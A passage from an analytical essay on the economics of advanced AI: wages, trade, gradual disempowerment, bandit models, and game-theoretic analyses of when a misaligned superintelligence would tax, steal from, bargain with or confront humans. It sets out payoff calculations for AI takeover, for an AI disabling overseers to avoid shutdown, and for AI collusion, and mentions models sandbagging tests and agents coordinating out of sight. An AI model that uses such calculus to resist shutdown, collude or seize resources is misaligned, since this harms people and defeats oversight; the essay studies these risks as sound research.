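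By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the world's computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains together would perform at most about 10²⁸. Labour's share of income would then be close to zero, even if every worker were as well paid as before.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would earn what such workers earned before AI. The model assumes that the market uses labour efficiently, so the group could not do better there than in the AI economy. Some individuals could still lose heavily. If AI suddenly learns the last task that only a certain group of workers could do, their wage drops at once.

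But the zone also needs land and energy. If these are scarce too, its inhabitants have to compete with AI for them, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about wages then fails. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, even excluding income from compute. That rise could go to landowners, however, and a person who owns nothing except the ability to work could still earn less than upkeep.

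Recent prices suggest that the ceiling on wages could fall quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year, as summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

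At that rate, an AI that costs ten times as much as a worker for the same task would match the worker's price in about eleven months. The decline slows as a given level of performance gets older. After two years it is about 4.7-fold a year, and closing the same tenfold gap would take about a year and a half. The price of a given ability has kept falling even though demand for AI has grown enormously over the same period, whereas Smith's argument might lead you to expect that growing demand would stop the fall.

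The estimate covers mathematics, science questions and games rather than whole jobs, which may also involve physical work, checking and responsibility for mistakes. Companies may also have sold some AI services at a loss. In Restrepo's model, the fall eventually stops because every task needs a minimum amount of compute. The model does not determine whether a person could live on a wage equal to the cost of that compute.

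The supply of AI workers is growing as well. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. This is an upper bound, but it shows that AI is already far from the single machine in the first example.

Restrepo concludes that most income would go to the owners of compute. He suggests taxing it to pay everyone an income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. People could then live well with low wages or none, for as long as the ownership or the payments lasted.

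### Trade with ants

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to the hope that AI will trade with people. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues that this reply mistakes why people don't trade with ants. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks in walls, carrying glue to small cracks and driving other insects off crops. People can kill ants and take their crumbs, but they can't force ants to do most of this work.

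Grace estimates what an ant colony might charge for cleaning. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so $5 a day might attract them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass, which is more than the weight of crumbs she guesses would fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so the ants would be good value.

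Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want or promise anything in return, and an ant may be unable to remember an agreement for five minutes. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, they would save themselves trouble and the ants would live. An AI will be able to talk to people, so this obstacle to trade would not arise.

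Some existing arrangements support her view. Farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400, and beekeepers house bees in return for honey and pollination. In both cases, people found a way to benefit from what the insects do anyway, but the farmer or beekeeper sets all the terms.

Critics of the argument reply that an AI could replace people in a way that people can't replace ants. Nobody can yet build a cheap robot the size of an ant that finds its own food and reproduces. A superintelligence might be able to build something better than a human worker at any job. Grace largely concedes this and says people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She adds that AI might become very powerful well before it can do everything people do, which would leave people useful in a few niches for some time.

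Coercion is a harder problem for Grace's argument. Once two sides can communicate, the stronger one can make threats as well as offers. People who could talk to ants might put out honey, but they might also tell the ants to leave or face poison, which would be even easier. Grace counts this as a gain from trade, and the ants would prefer it to being poisoned without warning, but they would still lose the kitchen and get nothing in return.

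Her case therefore refutes the idea that a huge gap in power makes the weaker side useless, but it doesn't show that the stronger side would pay it a fair price, or enough to live on.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence even if every trade is voluntary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

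The process can happen without any AI rebelling or seeking power. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from taxes on wages, so it has less to lose by ignoring workers, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore their citizens. People also base their votes on news and advice that increasingly come from AI. These changes reinforce each other, since wealth buys political influence and political decisions affect who gets wealth. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of human influence could become permanent, and could end with people unable to meet even their basic needs.

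Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, objects that people can do well without being needed. They could own land, businesses and investments, and trade these or the income from them for whatever AI produces. Retired people already live comfortably this way. AI systems would not have to share human values for this to work, because trade benefits parties who want different things.

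Barnett also points out that any individual would be powerless if everyone else combined to rob or kill them. Most people do not live in fear of this, because laws protect them and others find it worthwhile to uphold those laws. He thinks the same could be true of humanity alongside more capable AI systems.

The comparison with retired people is only partly reassuring. Most of the workers and voters who uphold pensions expect to grow old, and many have parents who depend on pensions, but no AI will ever become a retired human. The law has also protected individual members of a society better than whole groups whose property a stronger group wanted, such as the Cherokee.

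People's share of wealth can also shrink without any theft. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own 1 per cent. People earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth, AI systems earn 10 per cent, and both reinvest everything they earn. After 99 years, each group owns about half, and people are about 125 times as rich as when they started. After another 99 years, people own about 1 per cent of the total, although their wealth is nearly 16,000 times what it was at the start.

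Barnett's optimism would be justified for goods that machines can make in any quantity, since people could buy far more of them than they can today. But the supply of land hardly grows. If its price rises in step with total wealth, people who could once have bought 99 per cent of it could then afford only 1 per cent. Those who kept their land would be safe for as long as the law protected it, but those who had sold it might not be able to buy back enough to grow their food.

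## Raiders, autocrats and a superintelligence that can steal

People can live off their property only if stronger parties do not take it. Courts and police usually prevent theft, but the strong sometimes hold back even where no law restrains them, because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to produce. Economists have found this restraint among African caravan traders and dictators. The economist Henry Thompson argues that the same incentive could also restrain a superintelligence that cares nothing for people.

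### Buying from armed caravans

In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans travelled from the Angolan coast into the interior of west central Africa for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, and some had thousands. The villages that supplied these goods usually had no defences and could get guns only from the caravans. A caravan could pick a weak village, rob it and escape to the coast before anyone caught up. Yet by the end of the century, producers in the remote interior supplied exports worth close to $4 million a year through Angola alone. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) tries to explain why the caravans bought so many goods they could have stolen.

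The villagers kept their stocks of rubber and ivory low, leaving the rubber in the trees and the ivory on the elephants, and asked traders to pay in advance. A boycott would not have protected them, because a caravan they refused to deal with could still come back and rob them. With stocks low, a caravan that attacked found little to take. One that left cloth, tobacco or alcohol could return months or even years later for the rubber or ivory it had paid for. The villagers soon used up these payments, so the traders could not take them back by force.

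Debt also gave traders a reason to keep villagers alive. A dead hunter could not deliver the ivory he owed, so his creditors gained by leaving him in peace and discouraging other caravans from attacking him.

Villages also demanded tribute before they would trade. Leeson interprets this as a kind of insurance premium. Caravans that intended to trade were willing to pay it, and their payments helped make up for what other caravans stole. Villagers often asked for things they could consume quickly, such as an ox or alcohol, or for novelties such as watches that the traders had no use for on the coast.

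None of this worked well for people whom traders wanted as slaves, because a village could not avoid having inhabitants to seize. Travellers rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important export, but often mention it in the second half. Even then, debt could be dangerous. One trader seized ten men and ten goats when a chief failed to repay him.

The timing supports Leeson's explanation, but credit probably had ordinary commercial uses too. One German traveller thought people would hardly bother to gather rubber or hunt elephants unless someone paid them first. Leeson's evidence comes from about twenty European travellers, who also describe caravans living by plunder where people had no guns. Their accounts show that armed traders could gain by paying, and that many did, but not how often they paid rather than plundered.

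### The bandit who stays

Leeson's caravans were always moving on, but Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, considers what happens when a bandit settles down. In the 1920s warlords ruled much of China and taxed it heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress roving bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This is puzzling at first, because Feng robbed people continually rather than occasionally, as the bandits did.

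Olson's explanation is that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will take it. People then stop producing things that bandits can steal, and everyone becomes poorer, including the bandits. A bandit who controls a territory and expects to stay can collect more over the years by taking only a share. His subjects know they will keep the rest, so they plant, build and save. He also gains by protecting them from other thieves. Olson compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle, and contrasts him with a wolf that hunts elk. (The rancher does eventually slaughter the cattle.)

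Suppose people would earn 100 without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces their earnings by 1. A tax of 30 per cent raises 21, 50 per cent raises 25, and 70 per cent raises 21. The ruler chooses 50 per cent, which leaves his subjects with 25. He will also pay for roads and irrigation as long as his half of the extra income covers the cost. Olson calls this stake in the whole territory's output an "encompassing interest".

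The ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. If he expects to fall within a year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. His subjects therefore have good reason to want him to live long and have a secure heir. His restraint also depends on his subjects producing more than they consume. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers have little or no incentive to keep slaves, because captives produce too little beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile.

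The economist Tyler Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Olson treats settled rulers as if they maximised profit, which Stalin and Mao did not. Both ruled for decades and seized grain to speed up industrialisation, contributing to famines that killed millions of the people they taxed. Olson does blame much of the cost of autocracy on rulers' appetite for military power, prestige and territory, but a ruler with such ambitions may sacrifice his subjects' future output to achieve them sooner.

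King Leopold II's rule of the Congo is another awkward case for Olson. Leopold owned the territory outright but still plundered it for rubber. Planters in Asia were already growing the trees that would soon undercut wild rubber, so he had a reason to sell as much as he could before then. A ruler who feels secure may still plunder his subjects if he expects their work to lose its value.

### Thompson's four situations

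Thompson published his model in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. He imagines a misaligned superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and its choice depends on how people can respond.

Suppose people can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Stealing the zinc is worth 100 to the AI if it goes unpunished, buying is worth 20, and a punished theft leaves it 50 worse off. It will buy if it expects punishment. But people will punish it only if doing so harms them less than putting up with the theft. If the theft would leave them 40 worse off and punishing it 10 worse off, the AI should expect punishment. If punishing it would leave them 60 worse off, perhaps because hospitals rely on the same AI, people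 will let the theft go, and the AI will steal. Thompson accepts that people may tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI might therefore steal amounts too small to be worth punishing, unless people punish small thefts to prevent later ones.

Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the territory around it. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The local AI can steal everything once and drive them away, or take a smaller amount each period and keep them. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by taking less. BaYaka foragers can similarly leave farmers who exploit them. However, people cannot take mines and farmland with them, and an AI too strong to punish might also be able to stop them from leaving.

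If there is no rival to flee to, the AI is in the position of Olson's settled bandit. It can tax people lightly enough that they keep producing, or take everything now and get much less later. Thompson's comparison uses four quantities:

- S is what the AI gets in the first period if it steals everything.
- s is what it gets in each later period after stealing everything.
- T is what it gets in every period if it taxes.
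- δ is its discount factor, which is higher the more patient it is.

The two policies are worth:

Tax: T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

Steal: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good if T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the AI taxes when its discount factor δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing 145, while at 0.5 taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims or steals, where T is the amount it skims and s is what it can still get after people have fled.

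Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it does not age and can keep backup copies of itself. In this example, an AI that taxes instead of stealing gives up 70 now to gain an extra 25 in every later period, a return of about 36 per cent. But if it could earn more than that by investing what it stole, perhaps in factories that build more factories, it would do better to steal, no matter how long it expected to live.

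An AI that could lose control to a newer system might steal too. Suppose its discount factor would be 0.99 if its position were safe, but it has a 30 per cent chance of being displaced each period. It should then value next period's income at 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69, of today's, which is below the threshold.

Thompson's last situation gives the AI a single chance to take from people. This might happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same zinc, so that none had a reason to preserve anything for later. People can then use the African villagers' method, mining only enough zinc for themselves and offering to mine more if the AI pays first. If the zinc is worth E to the AI on delivery, it is worth βE when the AI pays, where β is the discount factor for the time in between. Leaving people alone and doing something else is worth I. The AI therefore pays in advance if

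β ≥ I / E

If E is 20 and I is 15, β must be at least 0.75. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise come back and take what little they have.

This works only if people have little worth stealing. If the AI could immediately take things worth 18, buying on credit would have to be worth at least 18 to it instead of 15, so β would have to be at least 0.9. If it could take things worth more than 20, it would steal no matter how patient it was. Villagers could leave rubber in the trees, but people cannot hide the land, minerals and power stations an AI might want. People would also need to ask for a payment the AI could not take back, such as useful knowledge.

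Thompson describes each situation as worse for people than the one before. But in his ranking of payoffs, people who sell on credit do as well as people who can punish theft, and better than those who pay the tax. The credit arrangement is the less secure of the two if people have assets they cannot hide.

### When machines can work the land

In Thompson's model, stealing reduces later income because people stop producing. This assumes the AI cannot replace them. Suppose it can seize the land and run it with machines, getting 40 a period afterwards instead of 5. Taxing would then pay better only with a discount factor of at least 70/60, or about 1.17, which is impossible. Stealing brings in more than taxing in the first period and in every later one, so even a patient AI would do better by stealing.

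| What the AI gets each period after stealing | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None below 1 |

The threshold reaches 1 when the AI can get as much from the land without people as it collects from them in tax. Its machines need not produce as much as people do. If people produce 60 a period, pay 30 in tax and live on the other 30, the AI gains by replacing them with machines that produce 31, because machines leave it the whole amount. (The 31 is what remains after the machines' own upkeep.)

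Thompson replies that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, because the AI might have more valuable uses for its computing power. Suppose running the land brings in 40 but uses computing power that could have earned 35 elsewhere. The AI then gains only 5 by replacing people, and the threshold returns to 0.74.

The reply is sound while computing power is scarce. If the AI can add enough computing power to run the land for 2 a period, it gains 38 by replacing people, and taxing them is no longer worthwhile. So Thompson's argument has the same weakness as the argument that comparative advantage will protect wages.

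Even an AI that needs people now might tax them only until it can build replacements. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing forever is worth 300 in the original example. If the AI taxes for ten periods, then takes everything and runs the land with machines for 40 a period, its total rises to about 356. A more patient AI would gain even more from waiting. People who expected this might stop investing, as they would under a king without an heir, but that would reduce the taxes and might lead the AI to take everything sooner.

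### Whether rival AIs would compete for people

Rivalry protects people only if the AIs do not agree to tax them equally heavily. Thompson acknowledges that people facing colluding AIs would be in the same position as people under a single ruler. Experiments in which AI systems set prices give some evidence of how easily such collusion could arise, because a seller who charges less to attract customers is in a similar position to an AI ruler who takes less to attract people.

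Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, set up markets with four sellers, each run by a language model that chose a price in each of 200 rounds. The instructions told each model to maximise its long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The models could see one another's past prices but not communicate. Full competition would have led to a price of about 1.33, and a monopoly would have charged 2.05.

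When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly could have made. With Google's Gemini they captured 72 per cent, and with DeepSeek 24 per cent. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers. Mixing models from different companies did not by itself reduce collusion, although markets with one seller from each company were less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so more capable systems might behave differently.

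*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found several ways to weaken collusion. Two patient agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. This premium fell to 10 per cent when one agent was patient and the other short-sighted, and to 7 per cent when one had less market data than the other. Three patient sellers raised prices more than two did, but with five sellers the premium was only 3 per cent.

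However, a difference in model size hardly mattered. When a larger model faced a smaller one, prices were still 21 per cent above the competitive level. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, so a capability gap between AIs would not necessarily make them compete.

Patience makes an AI less likely to steal everything, but it can also make collusion easier to sustain. In Lee's market, each seller earns 0.20 a round if all four charge the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 a round until the others respond, and only 0.08 a round if they compete from then on. Thompson's formula also applies here, with collusion in place of taxing and the price cut in place of stealing. The seller will keep colluding if its discount factor is at least (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. An AI with a discount factor of 0.8 would therefore collude in this market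 and would tax people instead of robbing them in Thompson's example.

Outside such markets, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents using an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on another company, though these agents all came from one developer and were not rivals.

Human empires competed for furs around Hudson Bay but cooperated in dividing up Africa. AI rulers would have much more at stake than sellers in an experiment, and they might find it easier to monitor and punish one another. But collusion would probably be harder to maintain among many independent AIs with different goals than among two or three similar ones.

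Too much rivalry among AIs could be as dangerous as too little. Thompson's market for theft assumes that each AI has secure control of its own territory. If several AIs can raid the same people, each, like Olson's roving bandits, has a reason to take everything before the others do.

### An economy without property

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a world without property rights. Everyone is ranked by strength, and anyone can take whatever a weaker person has without losing anything. An outcome is stable when nobody wants anything that a weaker person has. Such an outcome results when the strongest person chooses first, then the next strongest, and so on until nothing is left.

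Suppose ten people share 100 loaves and nobody can eat more than 15. The six strongest take 15 each, the seventh gets the last 10, and the other three get nothing. Economists would call this outcome efficient, even if those three starve, because nobody can have more bread without someone else having less. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions, the jungle is efficient in this sense, as an ideal market is. Rubinstein says he intended the model partly to expose what economics students learn to take for granted about markets.

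In this jungle, the weak keep something only because there is a limit to what the strong can consume. If the strongest person could use all 100 loaves, nobody else would get any. A superintelligence that wanted a fixed number of paperclips might leave people plenty of zinc, while one that wanted as many as possible would take it all unless it had a reason to leave some. Thompson's AI has such a reason, because it gets more zinc later if people keep producing it. In the basic jungle model the supply is fixed, so sparing the weak doesn't increase it.

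Piccione and Rubinstein also consider production, which can make the jungle inefficient. The strongest person may be able to make what they want in several ways and have no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for others. An AI that could put its solar panels on either desert or farmland might use the farmland if it were equally convenient.

### Taxation without consent

Even if every assumption in Thompson's model holds, people under a single AI ruler survive but are subjugated, because the AI decides how much they may keep and they have no vote, no court and nowhere else to go. The model therefore gives a reason why a much stronger group might not eliminate a weaker one, but under a single ruler it does not refute the claim that the strong must either eliminate or subjugate the weak.

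Thompson accepts that his reasoning could apply to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education if this let it get more from them over time. He thinks this would protect them from pointless cruelty. But human slave-owners often found it cheaper to replace people than to take care of them. In most of the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths among enslaved people exceeded births for generations, and planters bought new captives from Africa to replace those who died. An owner has little reason to keep workers alive when replacements are cheap, and a superintelligence could have very cheap replacements in machines.

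Thompson also suggests that an AI might limit its own power so that people produce more. It could fix the tax rate, cap its total share or promise a fair hearing before it took anything. Human rulers have sometimes accepted such limits for this reason. But Olson argues that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because no judge or other power in the country can overrule the autocrat. He argues that England got an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights after 1689 because no faction was strong enough to dominate the rest, so each preferred limits that would also protect it from the others. People under an AI with no rival would have no comparable way to hold it to its promises.

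## Bargains and legal rights between humans and AI systems

People could not make an AI ruler keep its promises, but they may be able to make agreements with AI systems before any system is strong enough to rule. Matthew Barnett argues that people could live off their property alongside more capable machines, and he thinks even misaligned AIs would usually prefer an agreement to a fight. Critics doubt that such an agreement would leave people enough to live on, or that either side could trust the other to keep it.

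### Barnett's case for compromise

An AI with its own goals can get resources either by trying to seize everything or by working, trading and owning property under the law. Barnett gives the example of a paperclip-maximising AI that takes a job and spends its wages on paperclips. A takeover might fail or be discovered too early, especially if the AI needed many allies, and the fighting would destroy part of what it wanted.

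Barnett argues that an AI should compare a takeover with what it could get peacefully, and that its peaceful income may grow as a takeover gets easier. The AI may therefore leave people alone even when a takeover is easy, contrary to what many people assume. Suppose all resources are worth 100 and the AI can obtain 90 through lawful trade. A takeover would win all 100 but use up 12, leaving 88, so the AI obeys the law. If a takeover used up only 3, it would leave 97, which is better than 90. But if the AI's lawful share has meanwhile grown to 98, lawful trade is still the better choice.

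In this example, a takeover is worthwhile only if people hold more than the takeover would cost. Barnett's argument therefore works best when people have little left, which here means 10 at first and 2 later. People can demand no more than the cost of removing them, as with a weak state facing a neighbour that is certain to win.

That may not cover their upkeep. At Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, everyone would fit on about 4 per cent of the world's land, but farming now uses about a third of the world's land. An AI might be able to remove people for much less than that land is worth, for example by destroying their food supply. Barnett has suggested that people could be well off with a share as small as 0.01 per cent. This could be true of a share of everything AI systems might eventually control in space, but 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land is only about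 half the size of Belgium.

People would also need their share of land and energy from the start, when an AI would lose the most by leaving it to them. An AI whose industry doubled every year could turn one unit of resources into about a thousand in ten years.

Barnett also expects AIs to uphold a general rule against robbing the weak, because each will become obsolete when better models arrive. One objection is that a single AI's theft would hardly weaken the rule, so each would steal anyway. Barnett answers that the police can deal with individual thieves, and that AIs could rob a whole class of owners only by agreeing to do so. But AIs could also agree to protect obsolete AIs and not people.

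Barnett does not think peace is guaranteed. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent, assuming AI transforms the world this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Why a bargain could fail

Barnett accepts that rational parties sometimes go to war because they disagree about who would win, cannot trust each other to keep a deal, or cannot divide what they both want. He sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to AI with broadly human abilities and concludes that there is good reason to expect the first two.

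Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about their chances of winning a war because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and nobody has fought such a war. People and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An AI could demonstrate its strength, but a convincing demonstration might do serious harm or show people which weaknesses to fix. It could also hide its strength. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed badly.

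Trust is difficult because the balance of power may change quickly. AI abilities can jump as developers add data and computing power, and AI systems may learn to improve themselves. Few states gain as much power in a year as a new generation of AI might. Powell's reasoning about declining states implies that people who expected such a jump would have a reason to attack early, and that an AI that anticipated this would have a reason to attack even earlier.

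Goldstein also worries that neither side would know how to limit a war once it started. Enemies often rely on focal points, which are obvious limits that each expects the other to respect without a formal agreement. In the Korean War, for example, American aircraft generally did not bomb bases across the Yalu River in China. Human enemies can spare each other's cities, civilians and prisoners, but AI systems may have nothing comparable for people to spare.

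To make war less likely, Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and designing AI systems to analyse information more as people do. He also suggests giving AI systems territory, citizenship or a democratic state of their own. A cap seems the most useful of these, because it would slow the shift in power that makes promises unreliable. However, every leading developer would have to obey it. Territory would create a shared limit on fighting, but it would also give the AIs a base to fight from.

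### When an AI would confront its overseers

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain by disabling the people who can switch it off. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each period that it runs. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability q in each period. If it confronts them, it pays a cost C and gives up one period's reward, but it always wins and then runs for ever. With a discount factor of δ, the two choices are worth:

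Cooperate: 1 / [1 − δ(1 − q)]

Confront: δ / (1 − δ) − C

The AI confronts people if C is less than δ / (1 − δ) minus the value of cooperating. The table shows the results of these formulas for AIs with different degrees of patience.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown each period | Value of cooperating | AI confronts if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 |
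| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.3 | It never confronts |

Here a patient AI is more willing to fight, because it has more to lose from being shut down, whereas patience made Thompson's superintelligence more willing to tax people instead of robbing them. Closer supervision can also be dangerous, because the patient AI will give up much more to escape when the chance of shutdown rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If people respond by becoming even more suspicious, they further increase its incentive to escape.

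Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible unless the AI would lose more than it gained by confronting people, because otherwise people who understood its incentives would shut it down first. He expects an aligned AI to meet this condition because it would regard harming or disobeying people as terrible. Ensuring that an AI has such values may be extremely hard.

The assumption that confrontation always succeeds makes the result look bleaker than it is. If the patient AI in the first row would lose 10 by confronting, and a failed attempt would end in its shutdown, it would need about a 61 per cent chance of success for confrontation to be worthwhile, so it would not try at even odds.

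The model also assumes that the AI would fight only to avoid shutdown, since it earns the same reward each period whether or not people are in charge. With a cost of 10, lowering the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would keep the patient AI cooperative. This suggests a simple bargain in which people promise not to shut the AI down and it promises not to resist them. The bargain fails if the AI can also gain resources by fighting.

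Some AI safety researchers propose a more limited deal, in which a company pays an AI to do honest work or to reveal that it is misaligned. The company pays only after checking that the AI did not sabotage anything, so it needs safeguards that would probably catch sabotage, or several different AIs that might report one another. Such a deal could be useful before AI systems become strong enough to take over. But the AI has to trust a company that owns it, can delete it and may have lied to it in earlier tests, and it cannot sue if the company doesn't pay.

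### People and AIs under current law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein start from the lack of any legal remedy and argue that people would be safer if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue. They present these rights as a way to prevent war rather than something people owe to AIs, so the argument does not depend on whether an AI can feel anything.

Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that makes it. The company wants as much value from the system as possible, so if a model's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company gets most of the benefit of a replacement, but if a powerful AI resisted, everyone who might help the company could be in danger. An AI that expected to be replaced would have a reason to disable both its owner and the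 police and armies that protect the owner's property.

Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict as a two-player game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first, then the people's.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
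| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true of people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

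Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose. A small attack would also be unsafe for either side, since the other could survive and retaliate, so whoever attacks would try to disable the other permanently.

The result depends on how much a surprise attack is worth. If it were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would attack an opponent it expected to be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are plausible. They choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case, so a remedy that works there should also work in easier ones. They also treat humanity as one player, although people would disagree about whether to attack, and some might side with an AI.

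### A right not to be shut down

The most obvious remedy is to forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but its owners could still make it work for them nearly all the time. Salib and Goldstein model this by replacing people's option to attack the AI with an option to exploit it.

| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
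| AI obeys or ignores people | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An exploited AI now gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. People get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. Both sides do better than they would in a war, but people could not safely stop exploiting the AI, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking.

A small change in the payoffs removes even this uneasy peace. The right protects the AI by giving it part of what people would otherwise have gained from attacking. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Together they need more than 4,000, so if an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is not enough to satisfy both.

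The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. The AI's owners give something up whenever they treat it better, so they would gain by taking the right away later. If they expected the AI to become much stronger, they might prefer to break their promise while they still could.

### Contracts and repeated trade

People often manage to trade with strangers who want different things, and Salib and Goldstein attribute much of this to contracts. Without an enforceable contract, a buyer gains by taking the goods without paying, and a seller by taking the money without delivering. If both expect this, they don't trade. A court can make whoever breaks the agreement pay damages, which removes the reason to cheat.

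| | Payoffs without an enforceable contract | Payoffs with one |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one keeps it | 0 for that side, 5 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither keeps it | 1 each | 1 each |

People and an AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a war nobody would be left to sue the winner, and there might be no court. But a court could enforce small agreements. People might give an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a vaccine, and then make more exchanges like it.

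Salib and Goldstein argue that enough small trades would be worth more to humans and AI systems than one successful attack, making trade the best strategy for both. Each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, compared with 5,000 for attacking an opponent that does not fight back.

They leave discounting out of this calculation and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But for a sufficiently impatient AI, no number of trades would be enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that values next year's gains at 95% of this year's would value endless daily trades at about 21,000, but endless weekly trades at only about 3,000. Trades therefore have to be frequent or valuable enough to outweigh what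 the AI could seize.

The calculation also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, no matter how many trades came before. But an AI that traded profitably for years and then attacked would keep what it had earned. Only future trades give it a reason to stay peaceful, so they have to be worth more than an attack at every point, not just at the beginning.

Even then, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. When future trade is worth V to each side, trading is the AI's better choice only if it thinks the chance that people will also trade is above 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

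| Value of future trade to each side | Trust needed before trading is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 21,000 | 6% |

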